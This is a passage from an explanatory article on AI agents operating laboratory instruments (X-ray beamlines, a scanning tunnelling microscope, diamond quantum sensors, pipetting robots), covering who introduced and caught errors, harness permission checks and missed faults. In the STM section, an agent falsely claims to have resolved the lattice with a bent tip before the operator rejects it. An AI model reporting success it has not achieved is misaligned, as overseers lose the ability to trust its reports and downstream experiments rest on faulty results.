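which for three points is 1 in 15,625. The script could therefore have raised an alarm after four measurements. In practice it should allow for small errors in the stage's position and ignore points on the edge of the search region, where coordinates are often round numbers.

Another test needs no beam time. The harness could run the program that chooses positions on the same recorded data, first with the old minimum step and then with the new one. If dozens of suggested positions were the same in both runs, the setting would almost certainly have no effect.

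An agent might also have spotted the grid if someone had asked it to look at the plot. In the same session, the scientist noticed an extra peak in one measurement. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, but the agent then estimated its rough position from a graph of the data and wrote a second script that located it. Luthra and colleagues suggest leaving operational checks, which would include checking the minimum step, to conventional code and saving human attention for scientific judgement.

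### Who introduced the errors and who caught them

The minimum-step correction is one of 392 that Luthra and colleagues traced through the three sessions. They kept all 4,794 messages that the scientist and the agents exchanged, and built an audit program to analyse them afterwards.

The program used Claude Opus 5.5 to label each message by its main purpose, such as a question or a status update. It then extracted four types of events: ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. One message can contain many events. In the third session, the lead agent proposed 283 ideas but wrote 42 messages whose main purpose was an idea. The program then linked the events into chains. A correction chain runs from the participant who introduced the error to the one who first caught it and the one who fixed it. Two model raters applied the labels separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

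| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Introduced by specialist agents | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Introduced by the scientist | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Caught by the lead agent | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| Caught by specialist agents | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Caught by the scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Involved more than one participant | 61% | 68% | 59% |
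| Needed only a clarification | 38% | 41% | 32% |

For the remaining 6 to 10% of errors, the audit found no message that had introduced them.

The lead agent introduced the most errors, but it also wrote about 70% of the messages. Per 100 messages, the lead agent introduced about 6 errors, the specialists about 22 and the scientist fewer than 3. The comparison is rough because a specialist's message often reported a whole analysis, which had more in it to get wrong, while most of the lead agent's messages were status updates.

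Between 32% and 41% of the corrections needed only a clarification and no change to the code. The error in these cases was a misread result or a false claim about a setting. Such errors still matter on a beamline because the scientist relies partly on these statements to decide what to do next.

The harness may have affected the result in the second session. The lead agent had a smaller context window there, so it could take in less text at once. Claude Code had to replace older conversation with a summary 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other sessions. Specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors in that session, up from 30% in the first, and many of those errors were statements about the specialists' own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller window may explain this, but the sessions also had different scientific tasks, so the comparison cannot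 show whether the window was the cause.

The scientist introduced 21 errors, and agents caught 19 of them. In one case the scientist gave a value of q, the quantity that describes how far the X-rays scatter, that was off by a factor of ten. The lead agent questioned it and the analysis agent confirmed the mistake. The distance between repeating layers in a film is

d = 2π/q,

so the wrong q would have made the layers seem ten times too close together or too far apart. A mix-up of units is a plausible cause, since the two common units for q, inverse ångströms and inverse nanometres, differ by exactly ten. The scientist also named the wrong data folder, and in the third session said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk. An agent corrected the scientist's figure for the distance from sample to detector by using a calibration material whose scattering pattern is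 well known.

The scientist caught different kinds of mistakes, many by looking at plots. The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the upright rods when the target was the other arrangement, and that the software had reported rod directions for images with no valid peaks. The programs that produced these outputs did not flag them as wrong. The agents could more easily catch mistakes that contradicted a file or a log. They also made nearly all the fixes in the three sessions, while the scientist made only one.

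Most corrections involved more than one participant, but the figures don't show that a single agent would have missed more errors, because no single agent did the same experiments for comparison. The team divides its work by role, so when the lead agent notices an error in the analysis code, the analysis agent usually repairs it, and the audit counts two participants. The agents also shared a model, so they may have shared some blind spots, even though each worked from different files and messages.

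A larger gap is that the audit includes only errors that somebody caught. If the scientist had not looked at that plot, the minimum-step error would not be in the data. The 48% of errors that the lead agent catches in a session is therefore a share of the detected errors only.

Estimating how many errors nobody caught would require two reviewers to search the same records separately. If one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. The second reviewer's 30 are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together they have found 50, leaving about 10 that neither saw. Luthra and colleagues recorded only who caught each error first, so their data can't be used for this calculation. Even with the right data, the estimate would be too low if the silent errors were hard for both reviewers to see.

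### How far to trust the labels

Models assigned the labels, so the percentages depend on the models' judgement. Luthra and colleagues tested this with two OpenAI models and two human raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two people agreed on the main purpose of 57% of 60 sampled messages. Chance would account for about 19%, so κ comes to 0.47, which is moderate. Agreement between the audit program and each person was similar, at 0.44 and 0.48, on a sample that deliberately included hard cases.

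The correction chains did better when checked. The two OpenAI models accepted 84% and 79% of all 392, and a human rater accepted 18 of the 21 in a smaller sample. When the researchers kept only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted, the share involving more than one participant hardly changed, at 58 to 70%. But the human raters have the same initials as two of the paper's authors, so they were probably not independent of the study.

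Luthra and colleagues point out that the results also come from one beamline, one scientist and one agent platform. The scientist looked closely at the plots and recognised what was odd about them, but this is little evidence of how well people review agents' work in general. Someone newer to the technique might have taken a neat grid of points as a sign that the scan had run correctly.

### An agent that found a motor fault itself

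At another synchrotron, in California, an agent detected a hardware problem without being told about it. Zhantao Chen and colleagues described the case in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their agent aligns a single crystal in the X-ray beam, a slow job that takes up a good part of the time in many experiments. TMI, the University of Texas materials institute where Chen works, reports that the agent found and corrected alignment problems on an operating synchrotron.

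During the test, a motor that orients the sample had an unexpected offset, so its true position differed from the one the software assumed. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), the agent noticed the problem, changed its approach and accounted for the offset in later steps. The agent used an off-the-shelf model with no special training for the task.

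The difference from the minimum step lies partly in the task. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between layers of atoms and θ is the angle between the beam and those layers. In an invented example, a wavelength of 1 ångström and a spacing of 2 ångströms put the peak at 14.5 degrees. If the motor is off by half a degree, the peak appears when the display reads 14 or 15. The agent is already looking for that peak, so the mismatch turns up in the data it reads, although it still has to work out whether the motor, the mounting of the crystal or the assumed spacing is to blame.

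The agent had no such prediction for the map of the nanorod film. Each point on the coarse grid gave a good image, and the error was visible only in the overall pattern of points. An agent aligning a crystal would also have missed a wrong setting if the peaks had still appeared where it expected them.

Both accounts of the motor fault come from the universities of the agent's developers, and they describe the same incident. It shows that an agent can diagnose a hardware fault during a run, but not how often one would. Carrying the lesson forward is also risky if the diagnosis is wrong. If the crystal had been badly mounted and the agent had blamed the motor, it would have applied the same false correction to the next crystal.

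## Scanning tunnelling microscope: commands issued and movement achieved

Agents operating a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) had less to check their data against than the agent that found the motor fault in California, which had a prediction. In 2026, a team at Boston College gave language models control of an STM. In one run, the agent ordered 6,000 motor steps, which moved the tip by about 6.5 nanometres.

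### An image that depends on one atom

An STM maps a surface with a metal needle that ideally ends in a single atom. The microscope applies a voltage and brings this tip to within a nanometre of the surface. Electrons then cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance, d:

I ≈ I₀ × 10^(−d / 0.1 nm).

While the tip scans, a feedback loop raises and lowers it to keep the current steady. Software turns the record of heights into an image, called a topograph.

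The tip atom that sticks out furthest carries nearly all the current. If a second point on the tip ends 0.2 nanometres higher, it carries 1% as much and does no harm. If it ends only 0.05 nanometres higher, it carries about 32% as much, and surface features can appear twice in the image. The tip can also lose atoms or pick them up from the sample. The microscope cannot image its own tip, so the user has to infer the tip's state from images of the sample, where a bad tip and an odd surface can look alike.

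Restoring a poor tip is called conditioning. *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning* (Rashidi and Wolkow, 2018) describes the common methods, which are applying short voltage pulses between tip and sample or pressing the tip into the surface by a controlled amount. Either method usually takes many attempts because the operator cannot control where the atoms go. On the Boston College microscope, an agent applied two identical pulses in succession, and one made the image worse while the other improved it.

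### One call through the harness

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, describe the harness they built for this work, Quailbot. It gives the model four tools. One only reads values, and the other three set a value, ramp it gradually or trigger an action. A call that changes something goes through these steps:

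1. Before the run, people write a workspace file. It declares the parameters and actions the agent may use, and links each one to the measurements it should affect.
2. The model sends a call, and the harness looks it up in the workspace file.
3. The harness refuses every state-changing call unless the operator has enabled such calls for the run. A refused call never reaches the microscope, but it does go into the log.
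4. The driver passes an accepted call to the microscope's controller.
5. The harness takes the linked measurements and adds them, with the driver's result, to the model's input before its next turn.
6. The log records the tool, the arguments, the result, the measurements and any images. If a linked measurement fails, the log records the failure.

On the sputtering machine, the agent had to make a second call to find out what its first one had done, but Quailbot takes that reading automatically. *Exploring the Automation Solution in Experimental Science in 2025*, a blog post by Quailbot's developer about an earlier agent for the same family of microscopes, shows why. In one run, a voltage change failed for an unknown reason, and the agent saw the failure in its next observation and corrected it. Quailbot also links each action to its likely effects, so the model doesn't have to search every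 control panel.

The harness supplies the reading, but the model has to detect when it contradicts the request. Once the operator grants permission, the agent can pulse or move the tip without separate approval for each action.

### Two tips that passed

The agents had to condition a tungsten tip until it showed the atomic lattice of an iron telluride crystal at 4.5 kelvin. A human expert first taught them during a short apprenticeship. They recorded what they learned in notes, which had 40 entries by the end. One entry described a sequence of motor movements that was safe on this crystal but dangerous on another sample.

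After each experiment the researchers scored the images with a measure called BraggZ. They used a Fourier transform, which separates an image into repeating patterns of different spacing, so that a clear lattice shows up as four bright peaks. The score is the average height of those peaks above the background, measured in units of the background's typical spread:

BraggZ = ¼ Σ (Sᵢ − B) / D,

where Sᵢ is the strength of peak i, B is the median background and D is the median absolute deviation of the background. If the background is 2 with a spread of 0.5, four peaks averaging 12 give a score of 20. A score of 295 would need peaks averaging about 150.

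One successful run took 70.8 minutes and raised the score from 20.7 to 295.4. Another, with a different model and tip, took 116 minutes, and its final image scored 79.5. A human expert accepted both tips. The difference between the final scores has limited significance, because Cheng and colleagues set no pass mark and also judged the images by eye. Either a sharper tip or a cleaner patch of crystal could raise the score.

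In a run where the operator only started the agent, the linked measurements twice contradicted its expectations, and both times it changed its next action in response.

In one case the agent produced a tip that was also magnetic, which nobody had asked for. A magnetic tip adds the sample's magnetic pattern to the image. Cheng and colleagues suggest that agents might learn to make magnetic tips deliberately, but a user who wanted an ordinary tip would need to know about the extra pattern.

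The effect of a pulse is unknown in advance, so a fixed list of pulses cannot do this work. Cheng and colleagues make this argument about scripted sequences in general, but a script can also test the tip after each attempt and try again. Rashidi and Wolkow's 2018 routine used an image classifier to assess the tip and pressed it into a chosen spot whenever its quality had dropped. A language model is more useful when something happens that the script's author did not foresee, but the Boston College agents also needed the most help in those cases.

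### 6,000 steps and 6.5 nanometres

At low temperature, an STM's fine scanner typically reaches no more than a few micrometres. To reach a new area, the microscope uses a coarse motor called a walker. Piezoelectric elements, which change shape under a voltage, hold a carriage by friction. They shift it slowly and then snap back so fast that the carriage slips and stays where it is. Each pulse moves the carriage one step if the friction is right.

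The number of pulses sent to the motor is a poor measure of how far it moves. In *A very low temperature STM for the local spectroscopy of mesoscopic structures*, one pulse moved the carriage 50 to 1,400 nanometres at room temperature and 10 to 200 nanometres below 4 kelvin. The steps stayed reliable only while the rods were free of adsorbed water. The motor in *Variable-temperature scanning optical and force microscope* took steps about half as large going up as going down. Motors can also jam. An early version of the walker in *Low-temperature scanning probe microscopy using a tuning fork transducer* worked well at first but always jammed after several runs.

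In one run, nobody told the agent at the start that the walker at Boston College had jammed. The agent sent three commands of 2,000 steps each in the same direction. At 50 to 100 nanometres per step, which is typical of a similar microscope at McGill University, the tip should have travelled 300 to 600 micrometres. The researchers later traced impurities through the live-scan images and found that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometres, less than one normal step.

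The agent noticed that something was wrong whenever the tip landed, but it blamed the surface. It concluded that the tip had come down on something like epoxy glue, which it had learned about during its apprenticeship, or had walked off the crystal. Both explanations require the walker to have moved, and the agent never diagnosed the jam. It eventually recognised that its record held the steps it had commanded, not the tip's physical position, so it could not be sure where the tip was.

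Even if the agent had diagnosed the jam correctly, it could not have freed the walker itself. The software can change the voltage that drives the piezoelectric elements, but the team had disabled this control in the workspace file for safety. The agent could only have asked for help. It recovered after someone told it about the jam and adjusted the drive, and the final image passed the expert's check.

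In two other runs, the operator disclosed the jam at the start:

| Run | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jam not disclosed at launch | Sent 3 × 2,000 steps and blamed the surface | Tip accepted, after disclosure and a change to the drive |
| Jam disclosed at launch | Changed how it moved to new areas | Tip accepted, with no further help |
| Jam disclosed at launch, weaker model (GPT-5.4 mini) | Sent larger commands, up to 3,000 steps | No accepted tip, despite one message to resume |

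The comparison had only one run of each kind, so it can't show how much the choice of model mattered. But the weaker model's response had little chance of working, because at the rate measured in the first run, 3,000 steps would move the tip about 3 nanometres.

The images contained enough information to reveal the jam. After a real move of 100 micrometres, no impurity from the old image should still be in view. Ordinary software can test this by sliding one image over the other and calculating, for each shift (u, v),

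C(u, v) = Σ A(x, y) × B(x + u, y + v),

where A and B are the images before and after the move, each with its average subtracted. A clear peak near zero shift means that the tip is still over the same spot. The software should match the impurities and ignore the lattice, because a regular lattice matches itself at many different shifts. The absence of a peak proves less, since the tip may have changed between the two images. Even so, this check could have raised an alarm after the first 2,000 steps without a new sensor or a better model.

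### Faults that conditioning could not cure

In another run the tip was bent. The agent ran into repeated image faults and current spikes, and it claimed to have resolved the lattice, which the operator rejected. It also suggested that a second point on the tip was carrying current, and it stopped when it had run out of conditioning methods. A human expert then took over and could not resolve the lattice either, so the failure is weak evidence that the agent conditions tips worse than a person does. The false claim is more worrying, because without the operator's check the next experiment could have started with a tip that did not work.

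A long series of failed conditioning attempts is evidence of a fault. As an invented example, suppose that each attempt fixes a normal tip one time in five but never fixes a bent one, and that one tip in twenty is bent. If the attempts are independent, ten failures in a row raise the chance of a bent tip from 5% to 33%, and twenty raise it to 82%. A harness could use the same idea to call a person after a set number of failures, although the count would not show whether the tip was bent or had some other fault that conditioning cannot fix.

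Sometimes the agent lacked a control it needed. In one case it could not find a suitable clean area and proposed replacing the tip, although the tip may already have been nearly good enough. Reaching a fresh surface required turning the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software could not do, so a person turned it by hand. The agent then delivered a tip.

A ramp, which changes a setting in small increments, also made each action take far longer than the team had planned. Reading the setting back at the end of a ramp would not reveal this error, because the final value can match the request exactly. The harness can catch it by calculating the duration before sending the command. For example, a change of 2 volts in steps of 1 millivolt, with a wait of 50 milliseconds at each step, takes 100 seconds.

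### States that give the same readings

An agent cannot distinguish two physical states that produce the same readbacks, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why. For two possible states, s₁ and s₂, and a set of readings, y,

odds after = odds before × P(y | s₁) / P(y | s₂).

If both states produce the readings equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however long the model reasons. A better model can still start from more accurate odds, for instance because it knows how often walkers jam. It can also choose an action that would produce different readings in the two states. If no permitted action would, the agent needs another kind of measurement.

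In a hypothetical version of the jam, the images are too poor to match, and the agent puts the odds of a jam rather than a bad patch of surface at 1 to 19. Another failed landing would be equally likely in either case, so it would not change these odds. Suppose the microscope also had a position sensor that showed almost no movement in 99% of jams and in 0.1% of normal moves. One such reading would change the odds to about 52 to 1 in favour of a jam.

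Sensors like this exist for cold microscopes. In *Needle in a haystack*, Bustamante, Miyahara and colleagues (2024) fitted one to the McGill microscope to find a device about 100 nanometres across on a chip 10 millimetres wide. Four fixed electrodes sit below a fifth that moves with the sample. Each fixed electrode carries an alternating voltage a quarter of a cycle apart from the next. The current in the moving electrode has two parts, which give its position in x and y. The sensor is accurate to 0.5 micrometres. Since 2,000 normal steps cover 100 to 200 micrometres, a jam would be obvious after one command.

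Sensors can also fail. The moving electrode on the McGill microscope regularly came off when it was attached with one type of glue. An agent that relied on a loose electrode could wrongly conclude that a working motor had jammed, so the sensor needs a separate test, such as a short move that can be checked against the images.

An extra measurement separates only some tip states. Hofmann, Pielmeier and Giessibl (2013), in *Chemical and Crystallographic Characterization of the Tip Apex in Scanning Probe Microscopy*, scanned tips over a single carbon monoxide molecule, which acts as a probe and images the tip's front atom. Tungsten, iron and copper tips that faced in one particular crystal direction gave indistinguishable images. The researchers then measured the force between tip and molecule at different distances. The strongest attraction was 130 to 150 piconewtons for copper and about 250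 for both iron and tungsten, so the force identified copper but could not separate the other two in that direction.

After the researchers pushed a tungsten tip hard into copper several times, its image still looked like that of a normal tip, but the force curve showed that copper now covered the end. A more capable model could not have told from the image alone whether the end was tungsten or copper.

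Adding a sensor therefore helps more than improving the model when two likely faults require different responses and give the same readings on the existing sensors under every permitted action, but would give different readings on the new one. Shared hardware standards do not remove this limit, because they can only expose what an instrument already measures.

### A calibration error that was visible in the data

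A better model helps more when the existing data already point to the fault. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, found a case of this kind with an agent that measures single defects in diamond. Each defect has an electron spin that responds to magnetic fields. A microwave signal at the right frequency, the resonance, changes how brightly the defect glows under a laser. The agent first sweeps the frequency to find the resonance. It then applies two microwave pulses with a growing gap between them, a method called a Ramsey measurement. The brightness oscillates at

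f = |f₀ + δ|,

where f₀ is an offset that the experimenter chooses on purpose and δ is any error left over from the calibration.

The agent took the resonance to be at the lowest point it had sampled in the sweep. Its instructions sensibly warned it not to treat a successful fit as proof that a resonance existed, but it applied the warning too broadly and did not fit a curve to all the points. It set the frequency to 3.8759 gigahertz and, after a later sweep, to 3.8765, a difference of 0.6 megahertz. An error that large would move a signal expected at 1.0 megahertz to 0.4 or 1.6. The control software checked that every setting was within its allowed range, but this check could not reveal the problem. The agent considered a calibration error only after all the measurements were complete, when a person suggested one.

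Isogawa and colleagues tested how often models would spot the problem. They saved the project's files as they stood after each of five Ramsey measurements, then asked three models to analyse the new data without hinting at a calibration error. Each model had 100 attempts at each of four levels of reasoning effort. In a separate test, the models decided whether each of 96 frequency sweeps contained a resonance.

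| Lowest to highest effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed the calibration error | 7% to 20% | 11% to 34% | 16% to 49% |
| Saw a resonance where there was none | 1% to 17% | 15% to 53% | 27% to 45% |
| The same, when the prompt required a calculation | 3% to 1% | 4% to 0.5% | 1% to 0.5% |

Newer models found the calibration error more often at every level of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at the second-highest level, with 55%. An answer that mentioned a "residual frequency error" without linking it to the calibration counted as a failure. No model passed at the fourth measurement in any of 240 attempts. The models often recognised that the signal moved with the chosen offset, as it should, but did not explain the remaining difference.

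In the other test, more reasoning made the results worse unless the model also had to calculate what a resonance should look like. Without that calculation, the newer models also tended to raise more false alarms. GPT-5.5 made far fewer mistakes when it received all 96 sweeps at once, probably because it could compare them. A simple threshold on the depth of the dip separated all 96 correctly, but the researchers chose it after seeing the data, so it may not work on new measurements.

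The workflow for the live diamond experiments already required the agent to record, before each measurement, the signal it expected. The same step would be useful for the STM. An agent that had predicted a move of 100 micrometres or more would have had reason to check why the same impurities were still in view.

Researchers can also test calibrations separately. In *An AI scientist for autonomous quantum microscopy of magnetic minerals* (2026), an agent calibrated the coils that set the magnetic field in another diamond instrument. The researchers checked the result at 12 current settings left out of the fit and against an earlier calibration made by people. Comparison with the earlier calibration can reveal an instrument fault that affects every new measurement in the same way, because the fit and the 12 extra points could still agree despite such a fault.

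## Liquid-handling robots: runs that finish but yield bad data

A pipetting robot moves measured volumes of liquid between containers, often into the 96 small wells of a plastic plate. For each transfer, it pushes a disposable tip onto a nozzle, lowers the tip into the source container and raises a piston to draw up liquid. It then moves to the target well and lowers the piston to push the liquid out.

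The motors control the piston's position, not the volume of liquid. If the tip stops above the liquid, the piston makes the same movement but draws air. If liquid sticks inside the tip, the well receives too little. In both cases the log shows a completed draw and dispense, much as the agent at Boston College had a record of 6,000 steps from a motor that was jammed.

Expensive robots can sense some of these faults. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes machines from Hamilton and Tecan, priced at roughly $100,000 to $300,000, that monitor the pressure in each tip. Hamilton's software compares every pressure curve with the one expected for that liquid. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no pressure sensor and reports only errors in the Python program that drives it. The AEGIS system, which a team at Argonne presented in July 2026,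 adds two checks to the OT-2, one of the program before the run and one of the tip through a webcam.

### Valid code for the wrong experiment

A program can run without errors and still break a rule of the assay, the laboratory test it carries out. For example, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) can double a chosen stretch of DNA in every cycle, so 30 cycles can turn one stray molecule into about a billion (2³⁰). Scientists therefore include a no-template control, a well with all the reagents but no sample DNA. A signal there means that DNA got in by accident.

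In a hypothetical protocol, a single command transfers 5 microlitres each from sample 1, sample 2 and a tube of water into wells A1, A2 and A3 respectively, with A3 as the control. Unless the programmer sets an option called new_tip, the command uses the same tip for all three transfers, so the tip carries DNA from sample 2 into the water and then into A3.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
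| Python | Whether the program is valid code | Pass |
| Robot simulator | Whether the tips, positions and volumes exist | Pass |
| Fixed text patterns | Wording that usually means a reused tip | Pass, because the option is absent |
| Language model with assay rules | What the default does between A2 and A3 | Fail |
| Camera | Whether the tip fills and empties | Pass |
| Signal in A3 after the run | Whether DNA reached the control | Fail, but the run is lost |

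AEGIS gives the language model 22 written rules, one of which requires a fresh tip between any PCR template and the control. The model also receives a description of the Opentrons commands, so it doesn't have to recall the default. It returns the assay type, a decision on each rule with the wells involved, and an overall pass or fail.

Setty and colleagues tested this on 24 protocols. They planted one error in each of 13 and took the other 11 from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library. Five models each found all 13 planted errors. Two of the tutorials turned out to contain a real tip-reuse error, which left nine correct protocols for measuring false alarms.

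| Model | False alarms with the rules | False alarms without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Combining written rules with a model worked much better than using either alone. Without the rules, most of the models rejected nearly every correct protocol, and people would soon ignore such a check. Fixed text patterns without a model missed five of the 15 errors, four of them because finding the error meant following what the code does from one line to the next. Nemotron, whose weights are free to download, did as well as the best commercial models. It took about 57 seconds per protocol, compared with 6 for GPT-4o, but the difference hardly matters before a run of several hours.

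The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the researchers planted only errors that broke a rule the model had been given. The 13 single errors can cover at most 13 of the 22 rules. By the formula used earlier for GPT-5's clean record, 13 successes out of 13 are also compatible with a miss rate of about 21%. Claude Opus 4 did find all eight errors in three further protocols that each had two or three. Errors not covered by any written rule would be a harder test, which Setty and colleagues don't claim to have run.

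### Watching the tip

The camera check covers the physical faults. It uses four images of each transfer, taken as the tip draws liquid, travels, dispenses and lifts away. Software finds the tip in each image and crops the image around it to 48 × 48 grey pixels, so each transfer becomes a list of 9,216 numbers, x. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds patterns in normal transfers. Fifteen patterns, combined in different proportions, reproduce 97.7% of the variation among 26 normal transfers.

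For each new transfer, the software builds the closest match it can from those patterns, x̂, and calculates

error = ‖x − x̂‖².

A tip with liquid left in it should match poorly because it doesn't look like any normal transfer. The method needs no examples of failures, so it suits a laboratory that has few.

The team planted 36 faults with the robot's large pipette. To simulate use on a new plate, they trained the software on all the other plates and had it set its alarm threshold using one normal well from the plate being tested.

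| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Only 25% of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| Only 50% dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| 75% dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |
| All faults | 23 of 36 |

The software also raised false alarms on 6 of the 10 normal wells left for testing. Of its 29 alarms, 23 were real, which gives a precision of 79%, but that figure depends on a test set in which most wells were faulty. If r is the share of faults caught, f the share of normal wells that raise an alarm and π the share of wells that are faulty, then

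precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If r = 0.64, f = 0.6 and one well in 50 is faulty, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Ten wells are too few to estimate f precisely, but even if f were much lower, most alarms on a plate with few faulty wells would be false.

In AEGIS, PCA therefore only selects suspicious wells. Claude Opus 4.7 then looks at the four images and decides whether to pause the robot. It is prompted to give a sceptical, a routine and an expert assessment, and a single "fail" is enough to pause. The researchers tested this live, with five runs for each fault, and compared it with sending every well to the model after the first six, which set the normal range.

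| Fault and liquid | PCA selects wells | Model checks every well |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run |

Dye left in the tip is easy to see, but a tip that never filled is harder to detect because after the dispense it looks just like one that emptied normally. The model tended to rely on the image taken after the dispense, while PCA detected the difference in the image taken in transit.

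Water is the biggest weakness, since many laboratory reagents are just as clear. The model also caused the only false pause in the live tests, on a normal well of water. A better camera would help with small tips, where PCA caught only 31% of faults, but a clear liquid in a clear tip would still have little contrast. Setty and colleagues instead propose measuring the plate from above after the run.

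The robot pauses about 13 seconds after a failed dispense. Capturing the images takes 4 seconds and running the model takes 5.5, and the robot then has to reach a point in the protocol where it can stop. This is soon enough to protect the next well if the protocol uses a fresh tip for each one, but if several wells share a tip, the next well may already be contaminated. The check also assumes that the first six wells of each run are normal. It can tolerate one bad well among them, but if a fault affected most of the six, the check would treat that fault as normal.

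### Wrong amounts before the robot starts

A robot can exactly carry out a protocol that follows every rule but contains the wrong amounts. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Their system, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, turns a chemist's plain-language request into a protocol for a large liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna.

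A supervisor agent divides the work among five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, choose heating and stirring, and write the final steps. Conventional code then converts the steps into the robot's file format. The researchers had found that code could do this without error, so the models' mistakes affect the chemistry rather than the file's formatting.

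The benchmark has five experiments, from a simple set of naphthalene samples to a timed synthesis across two plates. The team tried 20 arrangements of agents, models and checks, running each ten times per experiment. To score the amounts, they compared every chemical in every vial with a protocol written by hand:

nRMSE = √(mean of (x_generated − x_correct)²) / (largest − smallest correct amount).

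A score of 0.03 means a typical error of 3% of the range of amounts in the experiment.

One task called for battery electrolytes with up to 1% ethylene carbonate, which the robot would add from a 1% stock solution. A 500-microlitre vial at 0.4% needs 2 microlitres of ethylene carbonate, or 200 microlitres of stock. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, treated the stock as pure ethylene carbonate. A protocol with that mistake would add only 2 microlitres of stock, leaving the ethylene carbonate at a hundredth of its intended concentration. The robot could not flag the mistake, because 2 microlitres is a valid volume. Using the reasoning model o3-mini instead cut the error on this task by 82% with a single agent and 89% with several.

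AutoLabs also checks its own protocols in two ways. In guided checks, it looks for known types of mistake one at a time, such as using the wrong set of vials. These checks mainly improved the list of steps. In the unguided version, the model reviews the whole procedure and can revise it up to five times. This reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than half in the other arrangements. But the unguided check always used a reasoning model, which may account for part of the gain.

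Calculation tools made the amounts more accurate in the two experiments that one of the tools had been designed for, but less accurate in another that used 28% ammonia solution. In that experiment, the agent passed "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" to a function that works out a solution's concentration from its name. The function returned the wrong concentration without reporting an error.

How much this matters depends on the value returned. A 28% solution contains about 15 moles of ammonia per litre. If the function had used the figure for pure liquid ammonia, about 40 moles per litre, the experiment's three concentrations, meant to be 3, 9 and 12 moles per litre, would have been about 1.1, 3.3 and 4.4. The three conditions would still have differed, but the chemist would have linked each yield to a concentration nearly three times too high. As a simple safeguard, the function could return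 the name and strength it had assumed, for comparison with the request.

The team also gave the agents three similar procedures from earlier experiments. In one arrangement, this raised the score for correct steps by 4% to 12% in the four harder experiments. However, *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the later journal version, reports that earlier procedures helped in one arrangement and made results worse in another. The researchers attributed the worse results to irrelevant or conflicting information. An old procedure may supply a stirring speed that the request left out, but that speed may be wrong for the new experiment.

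A person reviews the protocol before the robot runs it. The expert mentioned earlier improved the results but missed some errors, including cap settings on the wrong plate, according to Rock-Torcivia. Protocols were less accurate when non-experts answered the system's questions than when an automatic reply told the system to use its own judgement. The quality of review therefore depends heavily on the reviewer, and a laboratory that adopts such a system because it lacks a robot specialist may not have a suitable one. The robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments, so most of the benchmark measures planning rather than physical results.

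### Simulating the bench

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* introduced another approach, software called VERID, on 16 October 2026. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERID keeps a digital twin of the robot's bench, a continuously updated record of every plate, lid, tip and well, including the volume and height of the liquid in each well.

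Before the robot receives a group of commands, VERID runs them on a copy of the twin. It rejects the group if a tip would hit something, draw from an empty well, enter a container it does not fit or pipette into a plate with its lid on. It also rejects transfers that would overflow a well. When the agent submits the commands for execution, VERID checks them again against the current state of the bench.

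In one test, an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon tried to lower eight tips into a trough of dye. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent immediately switched to mixing the dye with only seven tips. This prevented a collision but introduced an error that the simulator couldn't detect.

Later, the wells filled by the eighth tip came out 28% to 47% paler than the rest, which suggested a faulty eighth channel. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a test in which the first tip, instead of the eighth, stayed dry during mixing. The shortfall moved to the first channel, so the dry tip had been accurate. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which washed into the wells and added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12, an excess of 41%.

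The same film explains a second anomaly. Wells meant to get 24 microlitres should have been twice as strong as wells meant to get 12, but the actual ratio was

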